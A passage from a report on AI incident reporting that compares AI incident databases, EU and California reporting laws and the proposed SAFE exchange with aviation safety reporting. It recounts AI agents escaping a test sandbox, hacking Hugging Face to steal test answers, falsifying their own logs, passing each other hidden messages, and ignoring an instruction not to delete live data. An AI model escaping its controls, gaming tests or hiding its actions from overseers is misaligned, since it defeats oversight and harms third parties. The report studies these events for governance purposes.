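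The types of failure change too. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that a taxonomy of AI methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, expanded the AIID's terms for AI agents and coding assistants only in October 2026, when both were already in wide use. Editors do not have to retag older records, so a chart of "AI agent" incidents could rise after 2026 partly because editors had better tags.

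Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan that sorts the causes of AI agents' failures into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools an agent can use, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. Agents will probably still have tools and instructions in five years, whatever models they run on, so these may be AI's closest equivalent to phases of flight. However, nobody outside the AI companies certifies or standardises them.

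### Three attempts at common fields

The main alternative to the AIID is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which also depends on public sources and voluntary submissions. Agarwal and Nene compared the two databases in 2024 and found only six shared fields: an identifying number, title, description, date, developer and deployer (the organisation using the system). AIAAIC had twelve fields that the AIID lacked, including country, sector and technology, but did not record who was harmed, as the AIID did. Neither database held enough information to judge how severe an incident was. The AIID has since added a field for the systems involved, so the overlap is now slightly larger.

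The AIID's taxonomies do not solve this, because most incidents have not been coded. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University contributed a taxonomy of harms with 70 criteria. Another taxonomy, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), covers technical causes. By 2024, annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents and GMF to 188, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

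The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a form that every country could use. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts from 88 criteria in four existing systems, including the AIID and the OECD's portal for product recalls. It keeps the ten that appear in at least three of the systems and adds 19 others.

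Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory: title, description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the developer and the name and version of the AI system are optional. This makes it easy for the public to file reports, but a record can be complete without naming the AI system. An aviation record that left out the aircraft would be of little use to an analyst looking for a design fault.

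FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026, addresses the problem from the point of view of people who file reports. They surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 fields (one of OpenAI's) and 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI). Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models may have to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors.

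With FLARE-AI, the reporter fills in one form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. Three yes-or-no questions come first: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which people should report to the authorities instead. The answers determine which other questions appear. The software then produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of data so that other programs can interpret it. If the reporter has named a particular model, the software suggests sending the file to the model's developer and the relevant security agencies and databases, and the reporter chooses which of them receive it.

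A system like FLARE-AI could have helped in 1974, when United had no channel for sending TWA its warning about the Dulles approach. So far, though, FLARE-AI is a demonstration. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It also keeps no central copy of the reports, so it distributes them without pooling them. Recipients may not share categories either, even though they share a file format. FLARE-AI takes its harm categories from AIAAIC and its flaw categories from lists by OWASP, a software security organisation, but anyone who adopts the code can substitute others.

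### One deleted database, two records

Suppose that on 4 May 2026 an online retailer uses an AI agent to tidy its databases. A software company sells the agent, which runs on a frontier developer's model. An engineer tells the agent to delete old test records and leave the live customer records alone, then lets it work overnight. It deletes both, and because the latest backup is a day old, the retailer loses a day of orders.

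A person who knew all this might record it as follows under the OECD framework and the AIID's October 2026 guide:

| | OECD framework | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Account of the event | Title and free description | Title and a description of about 500 characters |
| Date | 4 May 2026 (optional) | 4 May 2026 |
| Severity | "Incident" or "serious incident" | No standard field |
| Type of harm | "Economic/property" | No standard field; the retailer goes under harmed parties |
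| AI's role | "Direct cause", perhaps also "human error" | No category; an editor checks that the harm would probably not have happened without the AI |
| Companies | One field for those that developed or deployed the system | Software company and model developer as developers; retailer as deployer |
| System | Name and version (optional) | Product and model names, plus a tag for AI agents |
| Autonomy | "High-action autonomy" (optional) | No standard field |
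| Ignored instruction | No specific field | No specific field |

An analyst could easily compare the descriptions in the two databases, but would have trouble counting incidents by category across both. The OECD records can be searched for severe incidents, or for those in which AI was the direct cause, but the analyst would have to read every AIID description to find the same information. The AIID can be searched for all failures involving a particular developer's models, while the OECD field mixes developers with their customers. The AIID's optional taxonomies would supply some of the missing categories if somebody applied them.

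The choice of OECD codes also depends on who fills in the form. The retailer would probably choose "direct cause". The software company might add "human error", because the retailer had given the agent permission to delete live records, and the framework counts incorrect configuration by an operator as human error. Both choices are valid because the options can overlap.

Neither scheme has a category for the most worrying part of the event, which is that the agent did what it had been told not to do. It may have misread the instruction, lost track of it during a long task, or understood it and gone ahead anyway. These faults need different remedies, but a reporter using the OECD framework could record all three as "direct cause". A careful reporter who knew which fault had occurred could explain it in the description.

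The two schemes differ more if the agent tries to delete the live records and fails because it lacks permission. Under the OECD's definitions this is a hazard, an event that could plausibly have led to harm. The AIID accepts near harm as an incident only if something independent of the system prevented the damage, and not if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. An AIID editor could argue about whether the retailer's permissions were part of the system, but would probably leave the case out or file it as an "issue", the AIID's term for a risk that has not yet led to an incident. The case would qualify as an incident if the engineer had happened to be awake and stopped the agent by hand. In aviation both versions would be occurrences, and an analyst would want to know about both.

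Databases can also differ in how they count repeated events, such as the same fault deleting data at 40 retailers in one week. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, introduced the "variant" for such cases, so that editors could attach repeated events to the first one without processing each from scratch. An OECD incident can be a single event or a series of events, so the 40 deletions could produce one report or 40. Incident counts in two databases could therefore differ by a factor of 40 even if both recorded the same facts accurately.

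### Whether coders agree

Even within one scheme, the coders (the people who assign the categories) may classify an incident differently. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 80% of cases and would have agreed on 20% by guessing, kappa is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

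Coders agree well when the setting is narrow. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers failures in the services that run AI models. Engineers sorted these failures into four root causes using a rulebook they had tested and revised, and a second round of labelling on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. This study is the closest of the group to aviation, because the engineers had inside knowledge and all the failures happened in the same kind of system.

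Broader collections are harder to classify consistently. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently classified 150 of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. This difference is to be expected, because public reports describe the victim better than the software.

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two coders first had to decide what counted as a separate attack on an AI agent. One found 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks were on both lists. On those 164, the coders agreed fairly well about the main type of attack (kappa 0.75) but poorly about which safeguards it concerned (0.37). The higher kappa leaves out their larger disagreement, over what counted as a separate attack, because coders can compare categories only for events they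 both recorded.

Perfect agreement between raters can also be misleading. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two raters gave 20 incidents identical labels. They classified fabricated legal citations by their consequence, legal liability, rather than their cause, false model output. Another pair could reasonably have classified them by cause, agreed just as perfectly, and produced different statistics.

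Language models can do some of this work. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) had a version of Claude classify the whole AIID and rate the severity of each harm. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, on the 1-to-5 scale used by the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which displays the results. Newer models probably do better, but they can't supply facts missing from the reports. Mylius traced some of the widest disagreements to reports that were inconsistent or had too little detail.

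### A small core or open categories

Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a common form now, because aligning separate systems later would be slow and expensive. Europe's experience with incompatible national databases supports this argument. A short list of shared fields would at least let analysts find related reports, and it is achievable, since the AIID and AIAAIC already had six fields in common. According to McGregor, the standards bodies ETSI and ISO are also using the OECD framework as a starting point, so its choices may soon be hard to change.

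The argument against fixing categories early is that people file new events under old headings. A form designed around chatbots would have had no obvious place for an agent that deletes a database, and reporters might have called it a wrong answer or chosen "other". *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), which introduced GMF, advises annotators to consult similar past incidents when a report lacks technical detail. This is sensible for familiar failures, but it makes a new kind of failure more likely to get an old label. GMF limits this risk by having annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential".

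Sidhu and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these positions. They think conflicting definitions of an incident are a problem, because definitions determine who has to report. But they also think several taxonomies can usefully describe the same incident, since one analyst may care about the harm and another about the cause.

The core should probably consist of the facts that are hardest to recover or correct later. If a pool keeps the full narratives, analysts can revise their judgements of cause or severity and have a language model recode thousands of old reports in a few days. But they can't recover the model version, the agent's permissions or the exact instruction if nobody saved them, particularly after the developer has replaced the model. Those belong in the core from the start, while categories that depend on judgement can be left open to revision. The OECD framework does nearly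 the opposite by making severity mandatory and the model version optional.

Developers are much better placed than journalists to supply these facts because they may have the logs. For the deleted database, a useful core record would include the model and version, the agent's tools and permissions, its instructions, what it did, and what stopped it or failed to stop it. Neither the OECD framework nor the AIID's standard record has a separate field for the last item. European analysts need this information to score an aviation near miss under the ERCS.

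## 2025 to 2026: reporting duties for frontier AI developers and what a few reports can show

Frontier AI developers have logs that journalists lack, and the EU and California now require a few of these companies to report incidents to a government. The requirements apply almost exclusively to incidents that have already caused serious harm. Europe's aviation authorities receive hundreds of thousands of reports a year, while the authorities that oversee AI will probably receive a handful, too few for most of the statistical methods used in aviation.

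### What developers must report

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets the deadlines in days. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal.

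Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the developer's response. The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days after that.

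The Commission published a template with matching fields on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). It has given less help on which incidents count as serious. Its draft guidance (European Commission, 2025) discusses the definition for a separate reporting duty, which covers high-risk AI systems, and expressly excludes Article 55.

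California's law, State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
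- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law reserves that term for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and in which the model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
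- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting laws for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and these laws define a critical safety incident in the same words.

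| | Aviation: Regulation 376/2014 | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other listed staff, and their employers | Developers of the most capable models | Developers of models above the computing threshold |
| Trigger | Listed types of event, most of them harmless | Death or other serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Injury, mass harm, or deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk |
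| Deadline | 72 hours to the employer, then 72 hours to the authority | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | National authority or EASA, then the ECR | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour cases, police or another suitable authority |
| What becomes public | Aggregated figures in yearly reviews | The code does not require developers to publish incident reports | Anonymised, aggregated yearly report from 2027; individual reports are exempt from public records law |

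The companies covered are few by design. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers".

### Where the thresholds sit

Nearly all the triggers in the two right-hand columns correspond to accidents in aviation terms, and one requires much more harm than that. In 2024, 14 fatal airline accidents killed 304 people worldwide, so at most five of them killed more than 50 people each. An aviation law with California's mass-harm threshold would have produced only a few reports worldwide that year.

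The retailer whose AI agent wiped a day of orders would have nothing to report in California, because nobody was hurt and the loss was small. In the EU, the developer could argue about whether losing a day of orders was "serious harm to property". If the agent had tried to delete the records and failed for lack of permission, neither law would require a report. The code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", but signatories send near-miss data only when it is part of a pattern connected to a serious incident they are already reporting.

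An incident in the summer of 2026 tested these limits. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had been measuring how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards and put the models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

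An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena find the law less clear, but they see why it might not apply. Nobody was injured, which rules out three of the four categories of reportable incident. Under the fourth, it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available. The exclusion for evaluations designed to bring out deception probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed this one to bring out hacking skills. The hardest requirement to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the event caused limited financial harm. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer has to settle all these points before it knows whether it must report, even though a report is meant to help settle them.

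The EU's reporting duty is easier to trigger, because the code's list includes cyberattacks even if no one is hurt. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable under the Act but future incidents may not be. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July at the latest, so the code's five-day deadline would have fallen no later than 26 July.

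In aviation nobody would have needed this analysis, because a comparable event would plainly have been an occurrence.

### No published totals yet

As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor California appears to have published how many reports it has received. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's register of agency reports lists that due date but no filed report (California Office of Emergency Services, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

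The Commission has confirmed one report, which OpenAI filed about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to message each other, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson would not give the filing date, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met any deadline. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties only on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the lab incidents as the first test of those powers. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic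 about safety incidents.

When totals are published, the number of reports may not match the number of incidents. A single EU incident that takes three months to resolve could generate an initial report, several updates and a final report, while the code lets a developer put several similar incidents into one report. A hack by an AI agent could also be reported to both the EU and three American states. Act legal suggests that the Commission's template needs a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, counting the incidents will take some work. A low total in California would not prove that few incidents had occurred or that companies had obeyed the law. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

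### From six reports to ten

Suppose that California receives 6 reports in one year and 10 in the next, all about separate incidents. That is a rise of two-thirds, and headlines would probably call it a surge. But if the underlying rate had not changed, each of the 16 incidents would have been as likely to fall in the first year as in the second, like 16 tosses of a coin. There are 65,536 possible sequences of 16 tosses, and 14,893 of them contain 10 or more heads:

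P(10 or more of 16) = 14,893 / 65,536 ≈ 0.23

So chance alone would put 10 or more of the 16 incidents in the second year about 23% of the time. The figures are also compatible with a large change. The ratio of the second year's rate to the first's has a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that the data do not rule out by the usual standard) of 0.55 to 5.6, so the danger may have fallen by 45% or risen more than fivefold.

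After a year with 6 reports, California would need to receive 15 the next year for the coin-toss probability to fall below 5%, a common cut-off. To pass the same test, a doubling needs about 10 reports in the first year, a 50% rise needs just over 30, and a 10% rise needs about 600.

Improvements are equally hard to see. If a new safeguard halved the true rate from six incidents a year to three, analysts would need roughly 20 incidents from before the change and 10 from after it to detect the drop. Collecting them would take more than three years on each side. By then developers would have replaced the models the safeguard was meant to control, and probably the safeguard as well.

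Large aviation databases do not have this problem. If the ECR received 200,000 reports in one year and 220,000 in the next, the difference would have a standard deviation of about √(200,000 + 220,000), or 650, from chance alone. The rise is 31 times that. If every event generated three reports, the totals would vary more, but the rise would still be 18 times that larger standard deviation, so chance could not explain it. But as with ASRS, the whole rise could come from a change in how readily people report.

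AI reports will suffer from both problems, and the coin-toss calculation probably makes them look more reliable than they will be, because it assumes that incidents happen independently. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a single faulty update could cause ten incidents in a week at ten different customers. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were acting together, so counting them as 700 incidents would be absurd. When events cluster like this, totals vary more from year to year than they would with coin tosses, and a jump from 6 to 10 means even less.

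### What a year without reports would mean

California's first summary could easily report no incidents at all, since its officials have already said that the best-known case did not qualify. A zero is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If incidents happen independently at an average of m a year, the probability of a year with none is e^(−m). Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest average that a quiet year leaves reasonably plausible:

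e^(−m) = 0.05, so m = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

A year with no reported incidents is therefore compatible with a true average of up to about three a year. Three such years in a row would lower the limit to about one a year, which would still be far too many for harm on the scale of SB 53's second category. These limits assume that developers recognise and report every incident. If they miss half, the limit after one year doubles to about six a year.

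Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works for any unit of activity. If a developer's agents run for a million hours without a serious incident, the developer can rule out only rates above three per million hours at this level of confidence. If customers then run the agents for 100 million hours a year, the test result would still be consistent with up to 300 serious incidents a year.

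The same calculation applies to airlines. An airline would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident to show from its own record alone that it is safer than the industry average of one per 5.6 million flights. At 500 flights a day, that would take 92 years. Airlines can use their reports of harmless events instead, but the AI laws require very little reporting of that kind.

### Flights, users and agent hours

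Suppose that the 16 reports were reliable and complete. Analysts would still need to divide them by some measure of exposure, and the choice could reverse the result. The figures below are invented:

| Exposure | First year (6 incidents) | Second year (10 incidents) | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 million, or 12 incidents per billion users | 600 million, or 16.7 per billion | Up 39% |
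| Queries | 1 trillion, or 6 incidents per trillion queries | 2 trillion, or 5 per trillion | Down 17% |
| Hours worked by AI agents | 1 billion, or 6 incidents per billion hours | 5 billion, or 2 per billion | Down 67% |

All three rows could describe the same company. Aviation mostly uses flights as the denominator, partly because the danger is concentrated around take-off and landing, and a long flight has one of each, just like a short one. AI has no such natural unit, because its dangers arise in different ways. The number of harmful medical answers depends on how many people ask medical questions, while the number of deleted databases depends on how many hours agents spend with permission to delete things. Total users would be a poor denominator for both.

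For the Hugging Face hack, the relevant exposure is the time OpenAI's models spent on hacking tests with safeguards off, probably a very small part of their total running time. Dividing one incident by all of OpenAI's customer queries in 2026 would give a reassuringly low rate that is irrelevant to the next such test. Similarly, the overall rate of collision alerts at Washington's airport did not reveal the danger on a single helicopter route.

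Public bodies count flights, so an airline cannot easily lower its accident rate by overstating its traffic. Developers hold most of the usage figures for AI, and cloud companies and software firms that resell access hold others. When people download a model and run it on their own machines, nobody may know how much they use it. The code lists nine items of reportable information and SB 53 lists four, but none of them measures use.

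An authority could ask developers for agent hours, which would be the most useful figures, split by what the agents had permission to do and by whether the developer or a customer was running them. California already has a suitable channel, because large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law does not say that the summaries must include hours. Someone would also have to check the figures, since a company under scrutiny could make its incident rate look lower by overstating its hours.

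### Getting more reports

The obvious way to get more reports is to lower the threshold for reporting. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even if nobody is harmed. They would also include unexpected events, events that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and events that expose a failure of safety measures. They argue that this wider duty is reasonable because the reports are short. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. For the most important events, they would have authorities require much more information.

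Politicians and companies have moved in this direction since the summer. OpenAI, which had opposed California's earlier, stricter bill, called on the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight.

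The Office of Emergency Services has defended the present scope of SB 53, saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Its concern about workload is fair, because aviation authorities and the NHS have collected many reports without analysing them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls for enough information on serious incidents to reach the government, and lists how to sort incident information among the choices California must make early. But a wider scope would probably add few reports at first. During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed cases in which their agents had got into outside systems without authorisation. A threshold that covered all of these cases would raise California's count from zero to a small number, which would be too few to show trends but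 would give analysts several real failures to compare.

Near misses would add far more data, since aviation's experience suggests that they outnumber serious events many times over. Developers could report them in batches. Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic reporting for less urgent matters because it costs less and does not distract engineers during an emergency. But developers would be counting different things. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour during training, testing or use. One company might record every blocked command as a near miss, and another only those that alarmed an engineer. Until developers agree on a definition, comparing their counts would mostly show differences in their rules for counting.

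Members of the public see failures that developers miss, and they can already report critical safety incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (Gailmard, Spence and Ho, 2025) proposes a broader system, similar to those that collect reports of medicines' side effects. It would collect reports of failures and harms after AI systems are released, starting small and expanding as officials learned what they needed. The reports would show regulators where existing rules fall short.

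A system like that could find some patterns without figures on how much each agent is used. Drug regulators often compare the share of each medicine's reports that mention a given side effect. Suppose users file 2,000 reports about one company's agent and 18,000 about all the others. Deleted files appear in 200 of the first group (10%) and 360 of the second (2%). That fivefold difference would be a good reason to investigate how the agent handles files, however many people use it, but it would not prove a fault. A news story about one deletion could prompt dozens of similar complaints, and programmers may use that agent for riskier work. The method also needs thousands of reports about everyday failures, so it would help with deleted files long before it helped with sandbox escapes.

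Automatic logs, like airlines' flight data, do not depend on anyone choosing to report. A developer's software could count every attempt by an agent to reach a forbidden network address or use a password it was not given, and divide the total by the hours agents worked. These counts could soon pass the roughly 600 events a year needed to detect a 10% change, so automatic logs are the most promising source of trends. The rule for flagging an event would have to stay the same across model versions, or any new rule would have to run alongside the old one for a while, so that a change in the rule is not mistaken for an improvement.

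Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that the OpenAI agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Unlike an aircraft, which cannot alter its flight recorder, an AI agent may be able to falsify the record of what it did. Its logs are therefore good evidence only if it cannot write to them. If flagged events fell suddenly, the logging would need checking before anyone treated the fall as an improvement.

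### Studying a few incidents closely

There will never be enough serious incidents to show a trend, so the better model for them is aviation's accident investigation. One well-documented case can establish that something is possible and how it happened. The investigators of TWA Flight 514, for example, found from a single crash that pilots and controllers understood the same clearance differently.

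Arnold and Llerena have compiled the questions that such a study of the Hugging Face hack would have to answer: how hard the sandbox was to escape from, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. These questions can be answered without a denominator. The code's final report, which includes the chain of events and a root cause analysis, would cover some of them, although the developer writes it, while California's short form would cover almost none.

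OpenAI restricted the outside investigation by METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. So the public knows that the agents left each other secret messages and that about 1,200 of them found the message board, but not why the warning signs in May did not prevent the attack in July, which is the part other developers could most easily learn from.

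An EU accident investigator would have had the legal power to obtain that information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the hack and may also be able to get it. But his is a law enforcement inquiry, which in aviation is separate from the investigation into causes.

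## 2026: who should hold AI incident reports and what should protect those who report

Since 2024, several groups have proposed that AI companies and their staff report incidents to an outside body, as pilots report to NASA. The proposals differ on who should hold the reports and what a company or an employee should get in return for reporting honestly.

### Proposals for an American hub

In June 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, published *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a plan for a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub. The plan was for Congress to set up the hub, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST would take NASA's role because it works closely with AI companies but does not regulate them. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report hazards as well as actual harm,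 and could choose to give their names only to the hub's staff. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year, roughly three to eight times the cost of NASA's contract for processing ASRS reports.

Robusto made the same case in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and argued that a hub with a legal basis could offer confidentiality guarantees that private databases can't. In 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced a bill for a public database of AI safety and security incidents, and a House committee approved another bill that would have required a report on establishing one. But Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that the United States had not enacted any of these proposals by July 2025.

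The hub would have protected companies less than ASRS protects pilots. Its staff could have passed incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which can take companies to court. NASA, which runs ASRS, passes on reports with names attached only if they concern crimes or accidents. Croxton and colleagues asked only for steps to minimise retribution against organisations that had reported voluntarily, and did not specify them. The main incentive for companies would have been access to data. Those that let the hub share redacted versions of their reports could have seen other contributors' reports sooner and in more detail.

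Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, had already questioned whether voluntary reports would be enough. They pointed out that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting under one set of minimum standards, with an independent agency to investigate the most significant cases.

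### From the July hacks to SAFE

Technology companies took up the idea after the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and stole test answers from Hugging Face. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). But the details came out a few at a time, and Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI to share what it had learned.

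Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation and said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wanted the law to require disclosure of security incidents (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake*, 2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

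Between the two disclosures, about two dozen organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, including Intel, Visa and BlackRock, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined. That day the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, published the alliance's draft of a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for public comment. The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the drafters.

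SAFE members would have to report three kinds of incident, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

- An AI system gets into or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It goes on probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to keep the evidence, including the prompts, the log of the agent's steps, the tools it used, and its identities, permissions and credentials. Press-based databases such as the AIID almost never contain this information.

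Suppose SAFE were already running and a member found on Monday 1 March 2027 that its agent had broken into a supplier's customer records. If the deadlines ran from the discovery, they would fall as follows:

| Step | Limit in the draft | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the supplier | As soon as possible | 1 March |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | 4 March |
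| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 5 March |
| Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate | 30 days | 31 March |
| Report on repairs | 90 days | 30 May |

The timetable resembles the European aviation regulation's limits of 72 hours, 30 days and three months, except that European airlines do not have to publish anything. The 30-day publication is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive, so a company's lawyers could probably delay it.

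The draft also addresses an excuse familiar from the summer's incidents: "Believing that an environment was simulated may explain an incident", but the member must still report it. Anthropic's testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which seemed to explain its attacks on real systems. In a September follow-up, however, Anthropic described editing one transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that its targets were real. The model still attacked, although it recognised that real harm was now more likely. A report filed within four business days would probably have contained only the first explanation. Anthropic could test that explanation because it had kept the transcript, which is a good argument for SAFE's rules on evidence.

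SAFE is still a proposal, listed as the current request for comments on the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*. If SAFE had existed in July, Hugging Face, the victim, could have reported the hack, but only OpenAI had the agents' logs.

### SAFE beside ASRS

The drafters present SAFE as aviation's method applied to AI, but they describe ASRS inaccurately. The Linux Foundation calls it a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents, although ASRS excludes accidents. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the harness, the software through which an agent uses its tools, to a flight recorder that experts open after an accident. ASRS relies on people's own accounts instead.

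Wei and Heim describe a reporting system in terms of seven choices. The table uses these to compare ASRS, the 2024 hub and SAFE. It splits the second choice into two rows and adds a last row for legal protection.

| | ASRS | Proposed hub, 2024 | SAFE draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Learning, and evidence for policy | Learning |
| Who reports | Individuals who work in aviation | Companies, staff, researchers, the public | Member organisations |
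| Who receives reports | NASA | Probably NIST | The exchange itself |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety, security and rights | Mainly security |
| Level of harm | Hazards and incidents, but not accidents | Hazards and actual harm | Actual breaches and some near misses |
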